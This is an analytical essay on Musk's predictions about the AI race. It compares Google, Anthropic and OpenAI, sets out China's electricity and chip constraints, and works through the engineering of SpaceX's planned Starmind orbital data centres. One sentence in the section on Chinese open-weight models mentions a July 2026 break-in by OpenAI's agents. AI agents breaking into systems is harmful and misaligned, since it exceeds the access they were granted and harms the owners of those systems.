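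Musk's forecast became harder to defend once he accepted that Anthropic could win, which he had previously ruled out. He then needed a reason to think that Google would still beat it, and he didn't give one. Compute could be that reason, since it was why he chose Google in 2025. But in July he judged the companies by their best models, and on that measure he would have had to choose Anthropic.

Musk may simply have been impressed by whichever company had done well most recently, since he named Google a few weeks after it took first place and Anthropic a few weeks after it released new models. Anthropic was also paying SpaceX for compute, which gave him a reason to be polite about it. His July assessment could still be right, but these are reasons not to treat it as a considered revision of the forecast.

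### Who is ahead now

No company leads on every measure, and some of the available figures are a year old or count different things.

| Measure | Leader | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality, Intelligence Index | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second, Neon third (Artificial Analysis, 18 November 2026) |
| Model quality, GDPx | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra first (Kan and colleagues, 26 November 2026) |
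| Price for a given quality | OpenAI at most levels | Measured the day before Neon's release (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) |
| Users | Unclear | Gemini app: 1 billion (October 2026). ChatGPT: over 800 million a week (October 2025) |
| Revenue | Google, if all of Google Cloud counts | Google Cloud: $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI: about $20 billion a year. Anthropic: about $10 billion a year (both February 2026) |
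| Compute | Probably Google | Musk's remark (August 2025) and Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capital spending (third quarter of 2026) |

The revenue comparison overstates Google's AI business. Google Cloud also sells storage, databases and security software, which businesses would need without AI, and Alphabet doesn't report AI revenue separately. Almost everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell is AI. Google is clearly the largest business of the three, but that doesn't show that customers spend more on Gemini than on ChatGPT or Claude.

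The compute row is also uncertain, because capital spending shows how much a company is adding to its own data centres but not how much capacity it already has or rents. It therefore understates the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic can use.

### Why Google's resources may still decide it

Alphabet's capital spending has more than doubled in a year, and most of the data centres and chips it is paying for will be used for models it hasn't released yet. Pichai said in July that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had already started for Gemini 4. If more compute helped Argon as much as DeepMind suggests, Google's models could improve further in 2027. Its rivals are adding compute too, so this helps Google only if it adds more than they do.

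Google could also do well without the best model. If the leading models stay within a few points of each other, many people will use whichever one is already in their search engine or phone. And if investors lose patience with AI, Google can cut its spending and live on its advertising profits. A company that needs new investment to pay its bills would have a much harder time.

All this makes Google very likely to remain among the leaders, but it has not put Google clearly ahead. Google already had the advantage in compute and data when Musk praised it in August 2025, and a year later its best model ranked tenth. By Epoch AI's figure for how fast training methods improve, twice as much compute would more than make up for the gap in methods that Musk considers usual. So if Google had put twice as much compute as its rivals into its best model, it should not have fallen so far behind.

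One likely explanation is that Google has to divide its compute between Search, YouTube, cloud customers and DeepMind, while a smaller company can put a larger share of its compute into one model. Another is poor execution. Google planned to release a large model in June but missed the date, so customers couldn't use it regardless of how much hardware Google had. The departures Axios described may have made this worse, since some of Google's best people were taking their ideas elsewhere.

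The quick recovery suggests that these problems were temporary. But Anthropic and OpenAI passed Carbon within three weeks, so Google hasn't shown that it can hold a lead. Google is a reasonable favourite in a close contest, and perhaps the best single choice, but Musk's "will win" implies much more confidence than that.

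## China's case for winning on Earth

Google's strongest advantage is its compute, and Musk expects China to end up with much more. In January 2026 he said on Peter Diamandis's podcast that China was on course to "far exceed the rest of the world" in AI computing power (Climateer Invest, *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'*, 2026). Ten weeks later he wrote nearly the same thing about SpaceX, which would "far exceed everyone combined". China and SpaceX can't both do that, so he presumably expects China to lead only while AI stays on the ground. "China on Earth" is therefore probably a forecast about compute too.

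### From chip factories to electricity

Musk's reasons for expecting China to win have changed. His earliest statement on the subject came in an interview with Ted Cruz, which Singju Post (2025) dates to 17 March 2025. When Cruz asked how America could beat China, Musk said America would probably lead for a few years. After that, he said, the winner would depend on who controlled the factories that make AI chips, and "if more of them are controlled by China, then China will win", as The Daily Wire quoted him. The News International's *Elon Musk says one factor could decide who wins AI race* (2026) covered the interview in September 2026 as if it were new.

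Neither country was winning by that test. Musk told Cruz that almost all the advanced chip factories were in Taiwan, and that a Chinese invasion would cut off the world's supply. America's advantage was that its companies could buy Taiwan's chips.

In August 2025 Musk wrote that Chinese companies would be the toughest competitors, citing their electricity supply and their skill at building hardware. By January 2026 he put electricity first. He expected China to produce roughly three times as much as the United States that year, according to investingLive, and thought it would simply "figure out the chips". He had once called chips the decisive factor. xAI's struggle to power its own data centres may have contributed to this change.

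Musk gave the fullest version of the argument in February. iTiger's *Elon Musk Predicts China's Total Dominance in AI and Manufacturing Sectors* reports that he treats electricity output as a rough measure of industrial capacity, because factories run on electricity. By that measure, a country with three times the electricity would have about three times the industrial capacity. He added that China refines twice as much material as the rest of the world, so almost every product contains something from China.

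This and his view that ideas spread between companies within about six months explain why he thinks an early lead in models won't last. A competitor can match a model within a year, while power plants and factories take years to build and then run for decades. They can also produce the equipment for more of both.

Musk has made similar forecasts about other industries. In November 2023 he said the ten largest carmakers of the future would be Tesla and nine Chinese companies, and in 2025 he worried that Chinese companies would fill the top ten in robots behind Tesla, according to Fortune (2025). In each case his own company comes first and China gets nearly everything else, much as in the March post. He seems to apply the same theory of Chinese manufacturing to whatever industry he is working in. The theory has worked well for cars, where China can make every important part, but China can't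 yet make the best AI chips.

### How much electricity China has to spare

Musk's figure of 500 gigawatts for America's average electricity use comes to 4,380 terawatt-hours a year. Suppose a country runs 100 gigawatts of data centres all year:

100 GW × 8.76 = 876 terawatt-hours

That is 20% of the American total, and it would be less than 7% of the Chinese total if China produced three times as much as America.

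Three times is too high for electricity output, though. China's National Energy Administration put the country's electricity use in 2025 at almost 10,400 terawatt-hours, about 2.4 times Musk's figure for the United States. China's capacity, the most its power plants could produce at full output, is closer to three times that of the United States. Much of China's new capacity is wind and solar, which seldom run at full output, so its lead in capacity is larger than its lead in electricity generated.

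| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity a year | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,400 TWh |
| Share needed for 100 GW of data centres | 20% | 8% |
| Growth in 2025 | Roughly 100 TWh | Roughly 500 TWh |
| Capacity added in 2025 | About 50 GW, all types | Over 400 GW of wind and solar alone |

The growth figures support Musk better than the totals do. At 2025 rates, China would add 876 terawatt-hours of supply in less than two years, while America would need almost nine. Data centres wouldn't get all of that growth in either country, because homes, cars and factories need electricity too. But China adds 500 terawatt-hours in an ordinary year, so it already has the suppliers and construction crews to keep growing at that rate.

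China is unlikely to run short of electricity for AI this decade. The IEA projects that all the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, less than a tenth of what China used in 2025.

Even China would struggle to power AI at the scale Musk discusses. He told Baron that there isn't enough power on the ground to add 200 gigawatts of AI a year (Rogers, 2026, *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference*). Each year's addition would need about 1,750 terawatt-hours, which is 40% of America's current electricity output and about three and a half times China's electricity growth in 2025.

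### The chips China can't make yet

For now, China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips to use it. Musk describes the opposite problem in America, where power is the limiting input.

The main obstacle is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print a circuit's pattern on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it isn't allowed to sell them to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older machines whose light has a much longer wavelength. It can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC therefore makes fewer working chips, at a higher cost, and can't easily match the newest designs from Taiwan.

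Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, which SMIC makes, and compensates for their lower performance by linking more of them together. In 2025 it introduced a system with 384 of its Ascend chips to compete with an Nvidia system that had 72 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system did about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's and used almost four times as much power. By that estimate, Huawei needed around three times as many chips and 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

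China can afford the electricity. If energy is 10–15% of the cost of owning a data centre, as Patel told Musk, using 2.3 times as much energy adds only 13–20% to the total. The main problem is making enough chips, because SMIC has to make three for every one TSMC makes, with worse machines. Nvidia has also released better chips since then.

China could buy more foreign chips than it does. By about mid-2026, the United States had cleared ten Chinese technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations older than Rubin. But according to the podcast *AI, Honestly*, Beijing had told its companies not to buy the chips, and none had been shipped. Beijing objected to depending on American chips and to a requirement that the chips pass through American territory before delivery.

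If China's leaders thought the next year or two would decide the race, they would probably have taken the chips. Refusing them makes more sense as a way to guarantee customers for Huawei. Hass (2026) writes in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to work even harder to make the whole chip supply chain self-reliant. Beijing aims to be self-reliant in AI by 2027, according to investingLive.

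That date looks very optimistic for the most advanced chips. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist, in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, that China was "closer than most people realise to solving the lithography problem". There is some support for this, as Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light by the end of 2025, though it had not yet made a working chip. But ASML needed more than a decade to get from its first prototypes to mass production, and Musk says a new chip factory takes about five years to reach high volume. Even if China had a reliable machine in 2028, it would probably not produce large numbers of chips until the 2030s.

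The AI Futures Project estimates that China currently has about 15% of the world's compute, which means the rest of the world has 5.7 times as much. If China tripled its compute every year while everyone else doubled theirs, it would need a little over four years to catch up with the rest of the world combined, and longer to "far exceed" it. China could grow that fast once it had its own advanced chips, but it is hard to see how it would do so before then.

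### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between six and nine months behind the best American ones. Wildeford's ranking in March had them nine months behind. In June David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the gap at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sacks was arguing that America could lose its lead because of regulation, so he had a reason to make that lead sound fragile.

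Epoch AI's estimate has a clearer method. It combines the results of many tests into a single scale, then measures how long Chinese models take to match each score an American model reaches first. At the start of 2026, Epoch put the average delay since 2023 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead of China's best in March, Webull reported. The two countries had traded the lead since early 2025. That contradicts Epoch's finding that American models reached each level first, unless Epoch and Stanford were measuring different things.

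They probably were. Earlier editions of the index used ratings from a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2026 figure also uses these ratings, a 2.7% gap on a rating of about 1,500 is 40 points, which means people preferred the American model about 56% of the time. Most questions people ask a chatbot aren't very hard, and a somewhat weaker model often answers them equally well. Long programming jobs and research problems separate models more clearly.

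Seven months can also make a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' index in February 2026, but by the end of September it was at least 23 points behind the best models. A developer seven months behind would then have had a model roughly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro, far from the frontier. If progress keeps speeding up, the same delay will mean a larger gap in ability.

Chinese developers could make up for their lag with more compute. At Epoch's rate of improvement in training methods, a company seven months behind would need about 1.8 times the leader's compute to catch up, and one nine months behind would need 2.2 times. All of China has about as much compute as one leading American company, so no single Chinese developer is near those multiples. It is impressive that Chinese developers have stayed within nine months of the leader with so little compute.

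The gap between Chinese and American models may be small because of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this, and Beijing rejects the accusation. Distillation would help a developer follow closely, but it becomes less useful as the developer catches up, because there is less to learn from the leader. If the accusation is largely true, the small gap isn't good evidence that China is about to take the lead.

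### Why a model that is behind can be more popular

Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on their own servers and charge for access. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, found that Chinese developers had 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers.

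A Chinese model can be seven months behind and still have more downloads because most users don't need the best one. A company that sorts customer complaints needs a model that does this reliably and cheaply. Once an open-weight model is good enough, the company has little reason to switch when better models come out. The company can also keep its data in-house and doesn't have to worry that a supplier will withdraw the model.

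American companies also use these models for serious work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. That same month, The Economist reported that some Trump administration officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese models, which suggests that more than a few companies use them. Musk opposed a ban because he thought it would do little to stop the Chinese developers from winning.

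The popularity of China's open-weight models doesn't necessarily bring in much money. When an American company runs a Chinese model on American chips, the model's developer may earn nothing. Download counts also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini, because those users don't download a model. China's lead in open-weight models therefore covers only one part of the market, though it could become more valuable if developing countries build their services on Chinese models and later buy Chinese chips to run them.

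Musk told The Economist there was a "good chance" that Chinese AI companies would become "the leaders at some point", citing the country's electricity and its ability to produce robots. In 2024 Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Because robots can build things, including other robots, they could let China's industry keep growing as its workforce shrinks. Musk was also impressed by Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

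### Money and the early lead

American AI companies attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, $285.9 billion compared with $12.4 billion, according to the AI Index. That money pays for chips and researchers, and it lets companies run at a loss for years while they build.

The ratio exaggerates the difference. Hass points out that state planning drives Chinese AI while private investment drives American AI, so a count of private money leaves out much of what China spends. Output was also much closer than investment, with American developers producing 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers producing 35. Private investors can also change their minds, as Alphabet's shareholders have shown. Capital gives America a large advantage now, but it is a weaker objection to a forecast about the 2030s than the chip shortage.

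An early lead might compound, which is a more serious problem for Musk's forecast. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin describes a common view in Washington that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly anything a person can, will use it to build still better AI and extend its lead. If so, a seven-month lead at the right moment could matter more than China's power plants.

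The host of that discussion doubted that anyone can win at AI, since it would be odd to say that somebody won electricity. General-purpose technologies spread, and the countries that gain most are often those that use them widely. This would favour China, with its enormous manufacturing sector. But unlike electricity, AI can help develop better versions of itself, and it already writes most of the code at some leading laboratories. If AI makes research three times as fast for the leader only, a seven-month lead grows to the equivalent of 21 months of progress at the earlier pace.

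Even then, the leader's AI would need chips, and new factories would still take time to build. Musk could argue that better AI would make hardware scarcer and more valuable. I put more weight on timing than on either analogy, because China's advantages in power and industry take years to turn into AI, while America's advantages in chips and models exist today. America will probably be ahead if AI becomes good enough to transform research and industry before about 2030, but China may well have solved its chip problem if that takes until the late 2030s.

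Musk's own timetable favours America. He told The Economist that AI might surpass the sum of all human intelligence within five years, or by 2031. That would leave China very little time to fix its lithography, build the factories and overtake the rest of the world in compute. He could still be right about both the timing and China, but only if China solves its chip problem unusually quickly or if reaching that level of AI first matters less than most people expect.

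### Why Musk's answer is to leave the Earth

On 20 August 2026 Musk called China the strongest competitor in AI. He was replying to the commentator Brian Roemmele, who had shared a December 2011 post in which Musk wrote that SpaceX had its American, European and Russian rivals nearly beaten and that the "end game is all about China". IT之家's *全球首富马斯克：在 AI 领域，中国是迄今最强竞争对手* (2026) reported that Musk said the same was true of AI.

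By November he was presenting AI in orbit as the only way for America to compete. In his interview with Baron, he said that putting between several hundred gigawatts and a terawatt of AI into space each year would let the United States produce more wealth than China. According to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Musk revela qué necesita EE.UU. para competir con China en IA* (2026), he said this would hold only if China could not do the same.

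"Only" is too strong, because America already has far more compute than China and can restrict chip sales, build more power plants or pay more for the electricity it has. Musk, who was speaking at an investment conference, also runs the company that would sell the launches. His argument makes more sense if he was thinking of the 2030s, with AI using several times as much electricity as it does today and China making its own advanced chips.

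Musk's condition may not hold either. In July, China recovered a stage from an orbital launch for the first time, catching the first stage of a state-owned Long March 10B rocket at sea. The day before Musk's August post, LandSpace became the first private Chinese company to land one. SpaceX has been recovering stages for years and has launched far more rockets. But China has also begun to put AI computers into orbit, and it makes most of the world's solar panels. If orbital data centres turn out to be cheap, China's factories could make the satellites too, and America's advantage would then depend on how long SpaceX could keep its lead in rockets.

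## How a data centre in orbit would work

SpaceX calls its planned constellation of orbital data centres Starmind. Each satellite would carry roughly one rack of AI chips. Most of its area would be solar panels to power the chips and a radiator, which is needed because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

SpaceX has already enlarged the design once. In June 2026 its first model, AI1, had an average of 120 kilowatts for its chips and a peak of 150, about what one of Nvidia's GB300 racks draws on the ground, according to Tom's Hardware. In August Nvidia (2026) announced that the satellite would carry an adapted version of a newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 AI chips. *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (Hively, 2026) gives this version's average power as up to 175 kilowatts. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше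 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) puts its peak at about 250 kilowatts, with help from batteries, and its wingspan at more than 75 metres. SpaceX hopes to launch prototypes in early 2027.

### An orbit in almost constant sunlight

A satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends much of its time in the Earth's shadow. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that at 550 kilometres it can be in shadow for 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit. To keep its chips running through the shadow, it would need heavy batteries and extra solar panels to recharge them.

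A dawn–dusk orbit avoids most of this. The satellite follows the line that divides day from night, so it always passes over places where the Sun is rising or setting, and the Earth rarely comes between it and the Sun. If the orbit kept a fixed orientation, the Earth's movement round the Sun would leave it crossing the noon and midnight sides of the planet three months later. But the Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the orbit. At the right height and tilt, the orbit turns by about one degree a day, which keeps it lined up as the Earth goes round the Sun.

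Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treats the time in shadow in this orbit as roughly zero, which is a slight simplification. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite at 600 kilometres would spend up to about 20 minutes of each orbit in shadow around one of the solstices, according to his general formula. Starmind satellites would therefore need some batteries or have to slow their chips for part of the year. Satellites in higher orbits would spend less time in shadow, and SpaceX's licence covers heights from 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

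Sunlight is also stronger above the atmosphere, at 1,361 watts per square metre compared with about 1,000 at noon on a clear day on the ground. If a panel on the ground averages 25% of its rated output, as Patel assumed, the comparison is:

1,361 ÷ (1,000 × 0.25) = 5.4

That slightly overstates the advantage of orbit. The best sites on the ground do better than 25%, especially if the panels turn to follow the Sun, and panels in orbit lose some output to heat and radiation. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the advantage over a good site at 3 to 5 times.

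A satellite doesn't need batteries to run overnight, which may matter as much as the extra sunlight. At the prices Patel and Musk discussed, batteries to run a one-kilowatt chip through the night on the ground cost about three times as much as its solar panels.

### From sunlight to chips

The panels in the June design produced 250 watts per square metre, according to Quartz (2026). That is 18% of the sunlight that hits them, so SpaceX is not relying on unusually efficient solar cells. Musk has since said that each satellite's panels will produce more than 250 kilowatts. At the June rate, that takes about 1,000 square metres of panels, which would receive about 1,360 kilowatts of sunlight. The panels reflect some of the sunlight they don't convert to electricity and absorb the rest as heat, which they radiate from their own surfaces.

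Turyshev assumes that wiring and conversion lose 5–12% of the power, and that by the end of its life a panel produces only 75–95% of what it did when new. Together, these losses would reduce the 250 kilowatts to between 165 and 226. An average of 175 kilowatts for the chips is therefore believable, though it leaves little for the rest of the satellite if the panels age badly.

Turyshev's example satellite delivers one megawatt to its chips and has 5,640 square metres of panels. Scaled down to 175 kilowatts, the area would be 987 square metres, almost the same as the estimate for Starmind.

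### Getting rid of the heat

People often object that chips in space would overheat. On the ground, air or water carries the heat away. A satellite is surrounded by a vacuum, so it can lose heat only by giving off infrared light. The formula for this is:

heat shed = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, σ, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the area in square metres, and T is the temperature in kelvin, which is the temperature in Celsius plus 273.

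Temperature makes the most difference because the heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A radiator at 77°C sheds about 38% more heat than one at 50°C. But the radiator has to be cooler than the chips, which automatically slow down at around 83–85°C. Forethought puts the highest useful coolant temperature at 40–60°C.

The ground version of the Vera Rubin rack accepts cooling liquid at 45°C, according to Nvidia. The liquid leaves the chips warmer than it arrived, so 50°C, or 323 kelvin, is a reasonable guess for the average temperature of Starmind's radiator. With an emissivity of 0.9:

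0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 323⁴ = 555 watts per square metre

At that rate, radiating 175 kilowatts requires 315 square metres of surface, and radiating 250 kilowatts requires 450. A flat panel can radiate from both faces, so it could be half that size, 158 or 225 square metres, which is smaller than a tennis court in either case.

SpaceX's June figures fit this calculation well. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026) gives the radiator an area of 110 square metres for an average of 120 kilowatts. It would need to run at about 48°C if both faces radiate, but at 109°C if only one does, a temperature hotter than the chips can stand.

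Turyshev's one-megawatt case needs much more area, 2,500 square metres. His version of the simple formula gives about 1,500 for a radiator at 77°C. The formula is for a radiator that faces only cold, empty space, and it leaves out the heat that a real one absorbs from the Earth, reflected sunlight and the rest of the satellite. A radiator that absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits needs 25% more area, and one that absorbs 40% as much needs 67% more. Other parts of the satellite can also block the radiator's view of space, and the pumps and other electronics add heat.

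Applying two of these corrections to Starmind brings it close to Turyshev's result:

| Radiating surface needed | 175 kW | 250 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula at 50°C | 315 m² | 450 m² |
| With 15% of the view blocked and 20% of the heat absorbed | 463 m² | 662 m² |
| Turyshev's one-megawatt case, scaled down | 438 m² | 625 m² |

Turyshev seems to count radiating surface rather than panel size, so a two-sided radiator might again be about half as large. SpaceX's June radiator looks small by this standard. Its two faces total 220 square metres for 120 kilowatts, while Turyshev's case, scaled to the same power, needs 300. SpaceX may have found a way to keep the radiator pointed away from nearly all outside heat, or it may have to run the chips more slowly at times.

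Cooling is a weaker objection than people often claim, because even in Turyshev's case the radiator is less than half the size of the solar panels. Making the radiator light and keeping it from leaking are harder problems than its size.

The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, according to Forethought. At that rate, one Starmind satellite would need more than 13 tons of radiator for its average load. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels could shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to one ton. NASA's ground tests of prototypes suggest about 90 watts per kilogram. Nobody has yet flown a radiator that light at the size a data centre needs.

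A larger radiator is more likely to be hit by tiny meteoroids and debris, and one hole can drain a cooling loop. Turyshev models the chance of avoiding any puncture as falling exponentially with area and time. If 100 square metres had a 90% chance of going five years without a puncture, 400 square metres would have only a 66% chance. The usual solution is to divide the radiator into sections that can be shut off separately. SpaceX's June design had spare pumping loops and shielding against meteoroids, both of which add weight.

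### How much each kilowatt weighs

Engineers describe a design like this by its mass per kilowatt, the kilograms of satellite launched for each kilowatt delivered to the chips. A lower figure means one rocket can carry more compute.

In Turyshev's one-megawatt case, the panels, batteries and radiator come to 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt. The frame, engines, electronics and other parts raise the total to between 34 and 59. SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts per ton on its *STARMIND* product page. That is about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, less than half of Turyshev's figure for the panels, batteries and radiator alone. In February, Musk spoke of 100 kilowatts per ton. A satellite that averages 175 kilowatts would weigh 2.5 tons by SpaceX's published figure and 6 to 10 tons by Turyshev's.

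The lowest figures in Turyshev's ranges add up to about 18 kilograms per kilowatt, so they wouldn't be enough to get SpaceX down to 14. The panels account for about 6 of that, before allowing for ageing and losses, the radiator for 5 and everything else for 7. A more compact radiator, like the one in the June design, could bring the total down to about 15. A figure of 14 is therefore not absurd, but almost every part would have to be as light as the most optimistic estimates.

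Part of the gap could come from SpaceX using peak power to calculate its ratio of power to weight. If so, the June satellite would weigh 2.1 tons, or 18 kilograms per kilowatt of average power.

Jin reports estimates of 30 to 50 satellites on each flight of Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket. If weight limits the number and Starship carries 150 tons, each satellite would weigh 3 to 5 tons, or 17 to 29 kilograms per average kilowatt. That range seems more realistic than SpaceX's figure of 14, but nobody outside the company can check it until a satellite is built and weighed.

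### Why answering questions is easier than training

Starmind satellites would send data to each other by laser and results to the ground through Starlink. The 72 chips in each satellite would be wired together much as they are in a rack on Earth. How well a job suits orbit therefore depends mostly on how much data has to leave the satellite.

Inference usually needs little data transfer. A question and its answer may come to a few kilobytes of text, and one user's request doesn't depend on another's. Signals take a few milliseconds to travel between low orbit and the ground, though relaying them through other satellites adds delay.

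Turyshev calculates that a direct laser link to the ground could carry an average of about 26 gigabits per second. He assumes a peak of 200 gigabits per second and a ground station in view of the satellite 20% of the time, and allows for clouds and interruptions. The average would be enough for some 800,000 four-kilobyte answers per second, far more than 72 chips could generate. The link could also deliver a new model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, in about ten minutes.

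Starmind's connection would differ because it goes through Starlink, which also has to serve internet customers. Text is so compact that sharing the connection is unlikely to be a serious limit. Video, or work that constantly reads from large databases on Earth, would be harder. Turyshev's ceiling works out at roughly 85 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing on a satellite of Starmind's size, and some jobs would exceed it.

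Training a frontier model takes far more chips than one satellite has. Each group of chips works on a different batch of data, then all the groups combine their corrections to the model before the next step. For a trillion-parameter model, one copy of the corrections is about 16 terabits at two bytes per parameter. Today's commercial links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, according to Forethought. Sending that copy at 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, so over 100,000 steps the chips would spend about six months waiting for data.

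Faster links would shorten the wait. Under Google's Project Suncatcher plan, satellites carrying the company's TPUs would fly a kilometre or less apart. At that distance, each pair of laser terminals might carry 1 to 2 terabits per second, which would cut the waiting in this example to between 9 and 19 days. Developers could reduce it further by sending less precise corrections or combining them less often. But the satellites would have to hold a tight formation and keep their lasers aimed at each other throughout.

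Turyshev lists long training runs among the jobs that suit orbit, as long as the data is already on board, while Forethought thinks the first orbital data centres will probably be confined to inference. Turyshev considers whether the connection to the ground can keep up, and Forethought considers whether the satellites can exchange data quickly enough among themselves. Training a frontier model requires both, so Forethought's conclusion is more useful for those models. A small model that fits on one satellite could still be trained there.

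Nvidia seems to agree about the near future. Nvidia describes Kyber Galaxy, the computer it has designed for Starmind, as a system for inference.

This limits what SpaceX could win by going to orbit, but it doesn't rule out Musk's forecast if by winning he meant having the most compute. Because so much compute goes to inference, SpaceX could in principle have most of the total without training anything in space. If winning means having the best model, SpaceX would probably still need very large data centres on Earth.

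### Radiation and chips that nobody can replace

Radiation damages chips gradually and can also flip individual bits in their memory. The gradual damage looks manageable. Google exposed one of its TPUs to 15 kilorads of radiation and found no permanent faults. Forethought says this is about 20 times the dose a shielded chip would receive in five years in orbit at 550 kilometres.

Turyshev's estimates leave a smaller margin. He puts the five-year dose at about 5 kilorads in a dawn–dusk orbit at 600 kilometres, behind a few millimetres of aluminium, so the TPU passed at only three times that dose. At 1,200 kilometres, his estimate rises to between 12 and 20 kilorads. Satellites near the top of Starmind's range may therefore need more shielding than those near the bottom.

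Memory can correct most flipped bits automatically. Forethought estimates that each chip would have 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors a year, or 0.7 to 7 for a satellite with 72 chips. If one occurs during inference, the satellite can reload the model and answer the question again. Errors would disrupt a large training run more. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 chips would have 3 to 27 uncorrectable errors a day and might have to go back to a saved copy each time.

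Ordinary breakdowns are a bigger worry. When Meta ran a cluster of 16,384 chips on the ground, it had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, but technicians could replace the broken parts. In orbit, no one can replace a failed chip, and its share of the panels and radiator may go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9% of the remaining chips fail each year. After five years, about 45 of a satellite's original 72 chips would still work, a loss of 38%.

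Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. That is probably too much, because most of the chips that fail will have worked for some time first. Turyshev gives a formula for how much losses like these raise the cost of each unit of computing:

cost multiplier = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the failure rate per year and T is the satellite's planned life in years. He applies the formula to the loss of whole satellites, but the arithmetic is the same for chips. A 10% annual failure rate over five years gives 1.27, and Forethought's 9% gives about 1.25. So the penalty is closer to a quarter, if the satellite can make full use of the chips that still work. The penalty could be larger for a model that needs all 72 chips at once.

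The failure rate is uncertain. SpaceX could reduce failures in orbit by running the chips on the ground first and removing those that fail early, and orbit has no dust or humidity to damage them. But a launch shakes the hardware violently, and a broken pump or power unit could disable the whole rack. SpaceX could carry spare chips, but they would add weight.

Forethought expects the satellites to last about five years, like Starlink's. A building on the ground can last 20 years and house several generations of chips, while an orbital operator has to replace the panels and radiator along with the chips. Five-year-old AI chips are far behind the newest ones anyway, which limits the waste. Turyshev shows that if chips on the ground improve by 20% a year, the multiplier rises from 1.27 to 1.93. Chips in a ground data centre fall behind at the same rate, so only the part of that increase caused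 by the delay before launch and the inability to upgrade the chips later is a cost of being in orbit.

The difficulty of repair remains a serious objection, though it looks more like a permanent extra cost than something that would stop the satellites from working. Slow links between satellites are a more basic obstacle to training, because buying more satellites doesn't remove it.

### What companies have tested so far

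Most of the hardware in orbit is tiny compared with Starmind. The start-up Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, on its 60-kilogram test satellite, Starcloud-1. Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space* dates the launch to November 2025. An H100 draws less than a kilowatt, so cooling it is much easier than cooling 72 newer chips, and one satellite can't test the links that training would need. Starcloud eventually wants to join modules of about 40 megawatts into a single station. That would replace the laser links with physical connections, but someone would have to assemble the station in space.

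China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in operation and has run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This shows that inference in orbit works on a small scale.

Google had done less in orbit than either when it announced Suncatcher in November 2025. Its main contributions were the radiation test, which is useful evidence for any company that wants to fly modern AI chips, and the plan for close formations, which has yet to be proven in practice.

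Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer it designed with SpaceX, on 1 December 2026. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that other companies' spacecraft might also use it. It has 72 Rubin chips for AI and 36 Vera processors to manage the work, the same as the rack on the ground. *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Nvidia's claim that it fits them into "one-third the size".

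Nvidia also wants to cut the weight to a third, but GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) describes both reductions as targets. Weight matters a great deal for SpaceX's figure of 14 kilograms per kilowatt. Nvidia's racks on the ground each weigh more than a ton, so one would take up at least 6 of those 14 kilograms on a 175-kilowatt satellite. At a third of the weight, it would take up only about 2.

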